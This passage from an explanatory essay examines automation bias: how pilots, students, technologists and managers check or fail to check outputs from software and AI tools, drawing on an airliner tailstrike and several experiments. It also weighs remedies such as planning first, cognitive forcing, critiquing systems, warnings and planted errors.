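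He did think one figure looked high, a temperature setting that determines how far the engines run below full thrust. He meant to look into it, but other tasks distracted him, and he believed later checks would reveal any mistake. The airline's procedures included five checks that could have done so.

| Check | What the pilots had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop entries | The captain silently checks what the first officer entered | He began, but activity in the cockpit probably distracted him |
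| Spoken comparison | The pilots compare the weights in the flight computer and the laptop | They left it out |
| Take-off data | Each pilot silently compares the flight computer's weight with the one on the flight plan | The ATSB could not tell whether they did this |
| Weights read aloud | The first officer reads out the same two weights | He read 262.9 as 326.9, then "corrected" it to 362.9 |
| Green dot speed | The captain compares two values of a speed that depends mainly on weight | The values were 225 and 265 knots, and he accepted them |

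The captain spent about half a minute on the laptop entries. During that time somebody in the cockpit made an unrelated remark and both pilots replied. The first officer was also preparing to read the departure clearance back to air traffic control, which probably explains why neither pilot started the spoken comparison. The wording of the third check could suggest that it was needed only if the weight had changed, and the weight had not changed.

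The fourth check came closest to exposing the error. The first officer had just read 361.9 from the flight computer, so he expected a similar number on the flight plan. When he saw 262.9, he assumed he had copied it wrongly and changed the first 2 to a 3, so the captain heard two weights that agreed. But the first officer had copied the number correctly, and 262.9 was the weight used in the calculation.

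The last check required the two speeds to be within two knots of each other. Both began with a 2 and ended with a 5, and the ATSB suggests the captain looked at the final digit because he expected any difference to be there. He may also have relied on memory, since he had not written the laptop's value in the required place. A minute earlier he had read out the 225 and the first officer had answered "checked", probably without comparing it with anything. The captain may have taken that reply as confirmation.

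The pilots also completed a sixth comparison, between the take-off figures in the flight computer and those on the flight plan. The two sets inevitably matched because both came from the same laptop calculation.

The figures themselves did not look wrong. In the previous two months the pilots had flown aircraft with take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes and take-off speeds that varied by more than 50 knots. All four pilots on board, two of them relief pilots, had seen very similar figures on this type of aircraft. The operating pilots told investigators that such figures had become "just numbers". In this case experience made the output more plausible, because the pilots had learned that almost any value could be right.

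The aircraft accelerated too slowly, but nothing in the cockpit showed how fast it should accelerate. When the first officer tried to lift off, the tail hit the runway. The captain called for full thrust with about 230 metres of runway left. The aircraft ran off the end, took off from the grass and struck a light and several antennas. The crew circled to jettison fuel and landed safely back at Melbourne.

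The accident is better evidence about distraction and shared checking than about time pressure or fatigue. Time pressure did not cause these mistakes, since the flight left the gate seven minutes early, and the ATSB thinks fatigue was unlikely to have played a part. The first officer did not act on a doubt because there would be later checks, and the captain seems to have accepted a speed partly because his colleague had said "checked". One of the relief pilots, also a captain, usually checked the calculation out of habit, but this time the first officer was using one laptop and people were blocking the other.

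Adding checks improves safety less when the same conditions weaken all of them. If each of five checks misses one error in ten, independently of the rest, an error gets past all five once in 100,000 times. But suppose that on one night in 100 the cockpit is so busy that each check misses half the errors. An error then gets through about once in 3,100 times overall, and nearly all of these failures happen on the busy nights. A sixth check would help less than it would if every night were normal, because it would also miss more errors on busy nights.

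The accident report describes one night when all five checks failed, so it doesn't show how often they had caught wrong weights before. The airline may have had good reason to trust them. But the ATSB found that serious events involving wrong take-off figures had occurred at least once a year over two decades, across many types of aircraft and operators. One of them, at Halifax in Canada in 2004, killed all seven people on a Boeing 747 freighter.

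### When people reject good advice

Telling people to trust their tools less after an accident like this can lead them to ignore good advice, which is also harmful. In another experiment in the NASA report, Skitka gave 80 students the same kind of flight simulation, half of them with an automated aid and half without. The aid gave correct prompts for 88 of 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions for the other six.

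Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.2 for those without it, and they followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. But they responded correctly to 83 of the other 88 events, compared with 72 for the students without the aid. Over all 100 events, they gave five more correct responses, so switching off the aid because of these errors would have made overall performance worse.

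The same students underrated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82% when by Skitka's measure it was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so a general warning to be more sceptical might have lowered their opinion of it further without making them look at the gauges.

People at work can also reject or alter a sound recommendation. Overriding a tool helps only if the person's answers are better than the tool's in the cases they change. Suppose five of 100 rotas are bad, and the ward manager changes 20, including four of the bad ones, which she fixes. The other 16 were fine. If she spoils more than four of those, perhaps by breaking a limit she did not know about, the ward ends up with more bad rotas than if she had approved everything.

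A ward manager who changes the software's rota will have trouble finding out whether her changes help or harm. When a planner changes a sales forecast, the eventual sales show whether the original or the altered figure was closer. But the ward never works the rota the manager rejected, so she cannot compare the two. She will remember the night when moving a senior nurse prevented a problem, but a harmful change looks like bad luck or a fault in the software.

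It is just as hard to judge whether extra scrutiny helps. At the software company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, even for the same author in the same month and after adjusting for size. They were also less likely to be reverts. Reviewers wasted some of that extra time if the AI-written code was sound from the start, but if their extra questions made it sound, cutting the delay would bring the errors back.

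## What makes people check more, and what it costs

A remedy for careless checking should help people catch errors they would otherwise miss. It should also do less harm, through lost time and good outputs wrongly rejected, than those errors would have done. Few experiments measure all of this. Some measure how many pages people open and others measure how many wrong answers they accept, and a remedy can raise the first number without changing the second.

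### Planning before seeing the tool's plan

If a finished plan stops people from thinking of alternatives, a designer could hold it back until they have made their own. Hayes and colleagues, who tested the military planning tool Weasel, report that the flight-planning researchers found this reduced the harm from bad suggestions. The experiment with 30 pilots supports this only indirectly, because none of the pilots had to finish a route before seeing the computer's.

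The Weasel experiment tested the idea more directly. Each of the 18 users tackled three scenarios and used a different method for each:

- Some drew up their own set of enemy plans, then saw Weasel's and chose one set or the other.
- Some drew up their own set, then saw Weasel's and could revise their own.
- Some saw Weasel's set before they drew up their own.

In the third scenario, five users repeated Weasel's mistake of leaving out plans in which the enemy covers every approach. Four of the five had planned first. Two of the three methods required planning first, so about 12 of the 18 users would have done so in any scenario. If planning first made no difference, four or more of the five would still come from those 12 about 44% of the time. The result is therefore too weak to show that planning first does harm, and it doesn't show a benefit either.

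Only one user left out these plans when working by hand, according to another of the paper's counts. If both counts are right, at least three of the four users who planned first had included such a plan in their own set, then dropped it after seeing Weasel's. Planning first had led these users to think of the missing possibility, as intended, but it didn't make them keep it.

Some of the four users may have had little choice. A user who had to choose one whole set or the other, and who preferred Weasel's for some other reason, lost the extra plan. The paper does not say how many of the four used each method. A designer can avoid this problem by letting people keep their own plan and add to it.

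This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The pilots who sketched benefited from working through the details, and nobody then offered them a competing route. The Weasel users also had to decide whether to trust their own work over the computer's. Planning first helps against weak automation bias, where people never consult the evidence, but it helps less against the strong form, where they consult it and then defer to the computer.

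If a ward manager filled the night shifts herself before seeing the software's rota, and the two differed on Thursday, she would have to decide which was right. Drawing up the whole rota by hand would use up the time the software is supposed to save. Planning only the seven nights would take much less time, but she would have to know that the nights are the part worth planning herself.

### Forcing people to stop and think

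Designers can also interrupt people just before they accept an output. They may delay the tool's answer, ask users for their own answer first, or prompt them to consider risks and alternatives. Researchers call these features cognitive forcing functions, and much of the recent work on them builds on a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues.

*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations did. But people tended to trust and prefer the designs that demanded less thought, even when they performed worse with them. Forcing had a more favourable effect on trust among people who enjoy effortful thinking. If this holds generally, the people most willing to accept forcing may be the ones who need it least.

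People find ways around features that annoy them. A manager who has to wait 30 seconds before she can press "approve" can spend the time reading her email instead of checking the output.

Making people work first does not always reduce satisfaction, though. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 study by Langer and colleagues in which people assessed job applicants with the help of an automated ranking. Those who studied the applicants before seeing the ranking felt more capable and more satisfied with their decisions than those who received it at the start. People may mind the work less than they mind an interruption with no obvious purpose.

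Lee and colleagues tried to build a purposeful interruption into VArify, their tool for checking a chatbot's answers about food and disease. The students in their first study had started with the answer, but the finished tool first shows a short summary of the facts it has retrieved. The answer appears only after the user ticks a box to certify that she has reviewed those facts.

Six food-science researchers tried this version. They inspected the evidence before revealing the answer, traced discrepancies to their source, and used their own knowledge to recognise gaps in the database. These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, and being watched while trying out a verification tool gives people a strong reason to verify. In daily use, ticking a box takes much less effort than reading the summary above it. A language model writes the summary too, so users may accept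 it as readily as they used to accept the answer.

### A tool that criticises instead of proposing

The flight-planning researchers also suggested, but did not test, having the person make the plan and the computer criticise it. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and their colleagues tried this in blood banks, where medical technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. A mistake can lead to a transfusion of incompatible blood.

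*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020; a 1990s study that the journal put online in 2020) compared two roles for the same kind of software. In one, the computer completed parts of the analysis on request. In the other, technologists did the analysis themselves while the computer monitored their work and pointed out mistakes. In a pilot study with 32 certified technologists, the version that completed subtasks led to 29% more errors than the version that pointed out mistakes.

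That percentage is relative, so there were 129 errors with the automatic version for every 100 with the critic. The technologists in the automatic group had asked for the help they received, much like the pilots who could request a route. Those pilots explored the fewest alternatives of the three groups. Asking for an answer seems to do little to stop people from accepting it too easily.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used a critiquing system with a group who had no decision support. Over four cases, the group with the system misdiagnosed significantly less often, and a difference that large would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence for critiquing, at least among trained people doing a task they already know how to do.

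Critiquing also changes what happens in cases the designers did not foresee. A tool that proposes answers then gives its user a bad starting point, as the computer did on the Cheyenne flight. A critiquing tool with a gap in its knowledge either makes no comment or flags something that is right, and the user still has her own reasoning to weigh against it. However, she may take the lack of comment for approval and make an error of omission. The 1995 result combines all four cases, so it does not show how well the technologists' own reasoning protected them where the computer's knowledge was incomplete.

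The drawback of software that only critiques is that people must do the work themselves. A technologist analyses blood samples anyway, so such software adds little to her workload. A ward manager would have to fill 140 roster cells by hand, which she bought the software to avoid. She could let it fill the day shifts, then fill the night shifts herself and have it check her choices. It would not flag the missing senior, but choosing the names herself might remind her of the rule requiring one.

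### Listing constraints and answering "why not?"

A display could show users which constraints the tool applies. Weasel has such a display, which lists its fixed rules in military language. One rule is that the leading unit on an approach must have a delaying or defending role. Users can also switch three other rules on or off and see how the enemy plans change. Hayes and colleagues wanted planners to understand the software instead of treating it as a black box.

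In their experiment, every user had a printed list of the fixed rules, and five still repeated the omission. Since nobody worked without the list, the experiment cannot show whether it helped. The list also contained no reminder of what was missing, because it left out the three rules that users could switch, including whether the enemy covers every approach.

Telling people what a tool considers can also make them follow it more. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, studied an imperfect decision aid in a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea. People who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used complied with it more and performed better. This is good when the aid is mostly right, but people may comply more without noticing what the aid leaves out. A list of four rules on a rota could easily have this effect.

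A list of what the software does not check would address the omission directly. No vendor can list every requirement of every ward, but the developers know that the program counts staff and not their experience. A line such as "not checked: who supervises whom" would remind the manager of Thursday's problem. Going by the fault-tree experiments, such a list should work better than a general notice that other requirements may apply, though somebody would have to keep it short enough to read.

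Some scheduling software can also explain why it did not do something. Bleukx, Boumazouza and colleagues, in *Modeling and Explaining an Industrial Workforce Allocation and Scheduling Problem*, worked on an aircraft factory where planners assign hundreds of transport tasks a day to teams of workers. A storm or a broken truck can make the day's schedule impossible. They use two kinds of explanation:

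- A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a group of constraints that cannot all hold at once, although the conflict disappears if the planner drops any one of them. It explains why the schedule fails.
- A minimal correction subset is a group of constraints that the planner can drop to make a schedule possible again, where dropping only some of them would not be enough. It shows how to repair the schedule.

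The same method could answer a ward manager who asks why the senior nurse is not on Thursday night. The software would add her wish as a constraint and look for a conflict. Suppose it finds this one:

1. The senior nurse works on Thursday night.
2. Nobody works an early shift straight after a night.
3. Friday's early shift needs four nurses.
4. Only four nurses, including the senior, are free on Friday morning.

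Any three of these can be true together, but not all of them. The manager now knows she can solve the problem by borrowing one nurse for Friday morning. She has also avoided breaking a limit she did not know about.

Tasks at the factory take between 15 minutes and an hour, so planners have little time to rearrange disrupted ones and often push them into the next planning period. Bleukx and colleagues found in computational tests that software could explain and repair disrupted schedules efficiently, but such tests cannot show what planners do with the explanations.

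The method has a more basic limitation with hidden constraints, because the software will never report a conflict with a rule it does not have. The manager gets a useful answer to "why not?" only if she has already noticed that the senior nurse is missing and asks about it.

### Reasons and evidence

An explanation meant to help people check a recommendation can make matters worse. In the experiment by Harbarth and colleagues, 90 people chose between two routes on a traffic map in 19 tasks. A system they believed was an AI always recommended leaving the original route because of a disruption. The recommendation was right in 15 tasks. In the other four, the map showed that the disruption was not on the original route, so that route was still faster.

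Half the participants also read a reason for the recommendation, such as an accident or snowfall and the wish to avoid a traffic jam. The median participant in this group followed two of the four wrong recommendations, compared with one of four in the group without reasons. The group given reasons also followed slightly fewer of the correct recommendations.

People who read the explanations did not see themselves as less careful, and they reported being less inclined than the other group to hand work over to an AI system. Almost 88% of all participants said they had not trusted the AI blindly. Based on questionnaire answers alone, the explanations would have appeared to work.

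The map was on the screen throughout, so everybody could see the evidence. Harbarth and colleagues suggest that details about the accident may have drawn attention away from its location, or that people follow advice more readily when it comes with any reason, but they tested neither idea. The first fits the task well, because the reasons described what had happened, while the errors were about where. In the maze experiments, by contrast, the highlighted path showed users exactly where to look for a mistake.

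Harbarth and colleagues based their design on a 2020 study by Wright and colleagues, which used a similar task but had the opposite result. In the earlier study, people followed fewer bad route suggestions when they received reasons, but the benefit disappeared when the reasons came with information about timing. Wright's participants, unlike Harbarth's, had other tasks to do at the same time. Together, the two studies do not support any general rule about whether reasons help.

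In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations when people could also easily open the sources. They asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could accept a verdict or ask for more research, and could click once to open either of the two documents the system had based it on. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain.

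| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Correct verdicts accepted | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 36% | 39% | 32% |

Far fewer people opened everything when they had explanations, but the small differences in what they accepted could easily be due to chance. The explanations may have replaced some reading without doing harm, or they may have done modest harm that a study of 208 people was too small to detect. The results count equally against the idea that explanations always increase over-reliance and the hope that explaining uncertainty will reduce it.

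All but three of the 208 people opened at least one of the documents provided as evidence. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on at least one linked source only 22–28% of the time. Putting the evidence beside the answer, instead of on another website, probably explains part of the difference. The task also encouraged checking, because the researchers had worded the question so that people would evaluate the system, and nobody had other work waiting.

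This care also led participants to send about 27% of the correct verdicts for more research. Doing so had no consequences for them in the experiment, but in a newsroom somebody would have to do the research.

Some participants also judged the evidence by its appearance. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and a few participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A link to evidence helps when people compare the claim with the source, but it can also make an answer look more finished.

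Lee and colleagues give an example for VArify in which a link to the source lets a researcher find an error. The tool connects pineapple with heart disease because its database records that pineapple contains ozone, which it associates with a heart condition. A researcher who opens the record finds that the source describes pineapple "treated with ozone". The software that built the database had mistaken a treatment for an ingredient. No explanation written from the database would have exposed this, because the error was already in the database.

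Breaking a score into its parts may not make people look deeper. Kupfer and colleagues showed some people a single matching score for each job applicant and others three separate ratings, for education, abilities and personality. People with the single score spent less time on the overview page, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they looked at the detailed pages or how many suitable applicants they chose. The researchers still advise against highly aggregated scores, but their results don't fully support this advice.

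### Warnings and responsibility

The same experiment is also a good test of two common remedies that are easy to apply, warning people that a tool makes mistakes and reminding them that they are responsible for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to fill two management posts. For each post, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

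The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the software did not recognise an academic title. These errors were visible only on the pages about each applicant's background, not on the overview page.

One group read basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and was told to check all relevant information. The third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

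| Average per person | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed background pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second post | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
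| Rating of own decisions out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

By some measures, the warning made people check more, but they did not choose significantly better applicants, even though they thought they had done better. A warning that increases confidence without improving decisions could even do harm, if people feel they have checked enough and stop.

This may be partly because the task was too easy. Every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement. People also did their extra checking for the second post on chatbot transcripts, when the errors were on the background pages. Across all participants, those who looked more at the background pages chose better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. Careful people may both look more and choose better, so this does not prove that more looking would have helped the others, but it suggests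 that warnings should include where to look.

The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on checking. Kupfer and colleagues describe a conflicting result from a 2000 flight-simulation study by Skitka's group, in which people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and made better decisions. The results may differ because students in any experiment already expect somebody to evaluate them, so a further reminder adds little. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people did better when responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when responsible for its outcome.

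Responsibility may have more effect at work than a paragraph about it has in a laboratory, because at work it can change who bears the loss from a mistake. A ward manager who bears only a quarter of the loss from a bad rota has little to gain from a full check. On the figures used so far, she would have to bear three-quarters of the loss before a full check was worthwhile for her. That is a heavy burden to put on someone for a problem the software caused, and it works only if the hospital traces bad nights back to the rota. It also gives her a strong reason to record that she checked, which takes less effort than checking well.

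Explaining automation bias to people may work better than only telling them to verify the aid. Kupfer and colleagues report that, in the experiment that compared crews with individuals, participants who learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the aid did better than those who were only prompted to verify it and those who received neither intervention.

### Error rates and planted errors

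A warning that a tool "may make mistakes" gives no idea how often it makes them. An accurate error rate is the figure the manager most needs to decide whether a check is worth making. It might also lead her to check less, which would be right if she had expected a rate of 5% and it turned out to be 3%.

People respond to such figures even when the figures are uninformative. In the fact-checking experiment, the system displayed its certainty with each verdict, and participants accepted 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the eight claims so that the system was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. The percentage therefore couldn't help participants decide which of these verdicts to accept. A hospital that displayed a confidence score on each rota would need to know that rotas with high scores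 were in fact better, or the scores would direct the manager's attention at random.

The training experiments with the life-support system showed that experiencing a failure changes behaviour more than hearing about one. Kupfer and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations plant errors in a tool's output and point out the ones users miss. They did not test this, but the findings on rare errors give some reason to expect it to work, because planting errors makes them less rare.

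A person who checks weekly rotas for 20 wards sees about 1,040 a year. If one in 500 is bad, she will see about two bad rotas a year and can easily stop expecting any. Planting one error a week raises the total to about 54 and also measures how well she checks, which is otherwise very hard to find out. If she catches 26 of the 52 planted errors, her true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 36% and 64%.

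Planting errors works much less well for a single ward. Five planted errors a year are too few to estimate the catch rate, since catching three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Somebody must also invent the errors, keep a record of them and make sure none reaches the ward, and staff may resent what feels like a trap.

People also learn from planted errors to look mainly for errors of the same kind. Anyone who plants an unsupervised night shift must already know the rule about senior nurses, and could enter that rule into the software instead.

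### What automatic checkers leave to people

The simplest way to enforce a known rule is to have a program check it. A program can test every cell of every rota in an instant without tiring, and it finds rare errors as easily as common ones. This check adds little if the scheduling program already uses the same rules, because a solution, as Bleukx and colleagues define it, satisfies every constraint.

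A checker is much more useful for plans written by an AI model, which can break a rule the user has clearly stated. Suppose a hospital has a model write 1,000 rotas and 100 are bad, 70 because they break a written rule and 30 because they break an unwritten one. A checker with all the written rules rejects the 70. Of the 930 that pass, 30 are still bad, so the share of bad rotas falls from 10% to 3.2%.

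This is a large improvement, but it lowers the value of a human check. The remaining errors all come from missing rules. If the manager catches 47.5% of them, as in the earlier example, a full check saves about £31 per rota and still costs £60. She would be right to stop doing full checks, and 30 bad rotas in every 1,000 would then reach the wards with a green tick.

She can do better by leaving rest periods and staffing levels to the checker and checking the rota only against a list of the week's needs that she wrote before opening it. This is worth doing if it finds as many of the remaining errors as a full check would and takes less than £31 of her time. She can add each rule she discovers this way to the checker, which then applies it to every later rota.

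The checker may discourage her from doing this. A row of green ticks makes the output look finished, and it is especially convincing because every tick is true. The display would help more if it also listed what the checker does not test, though the list could include only the things somebody has thought of.

There are some errors that neither can catch. Lee and colleagues found that food scientists could recognise a gap in the database when they already knew the missing fact, and concluded that nobody can verify information that is absent from both the tool and the user's knowledge. Similarly, a manager who hasn't been told that a nurse is newly qualified can't notice that the tool lacks this information.
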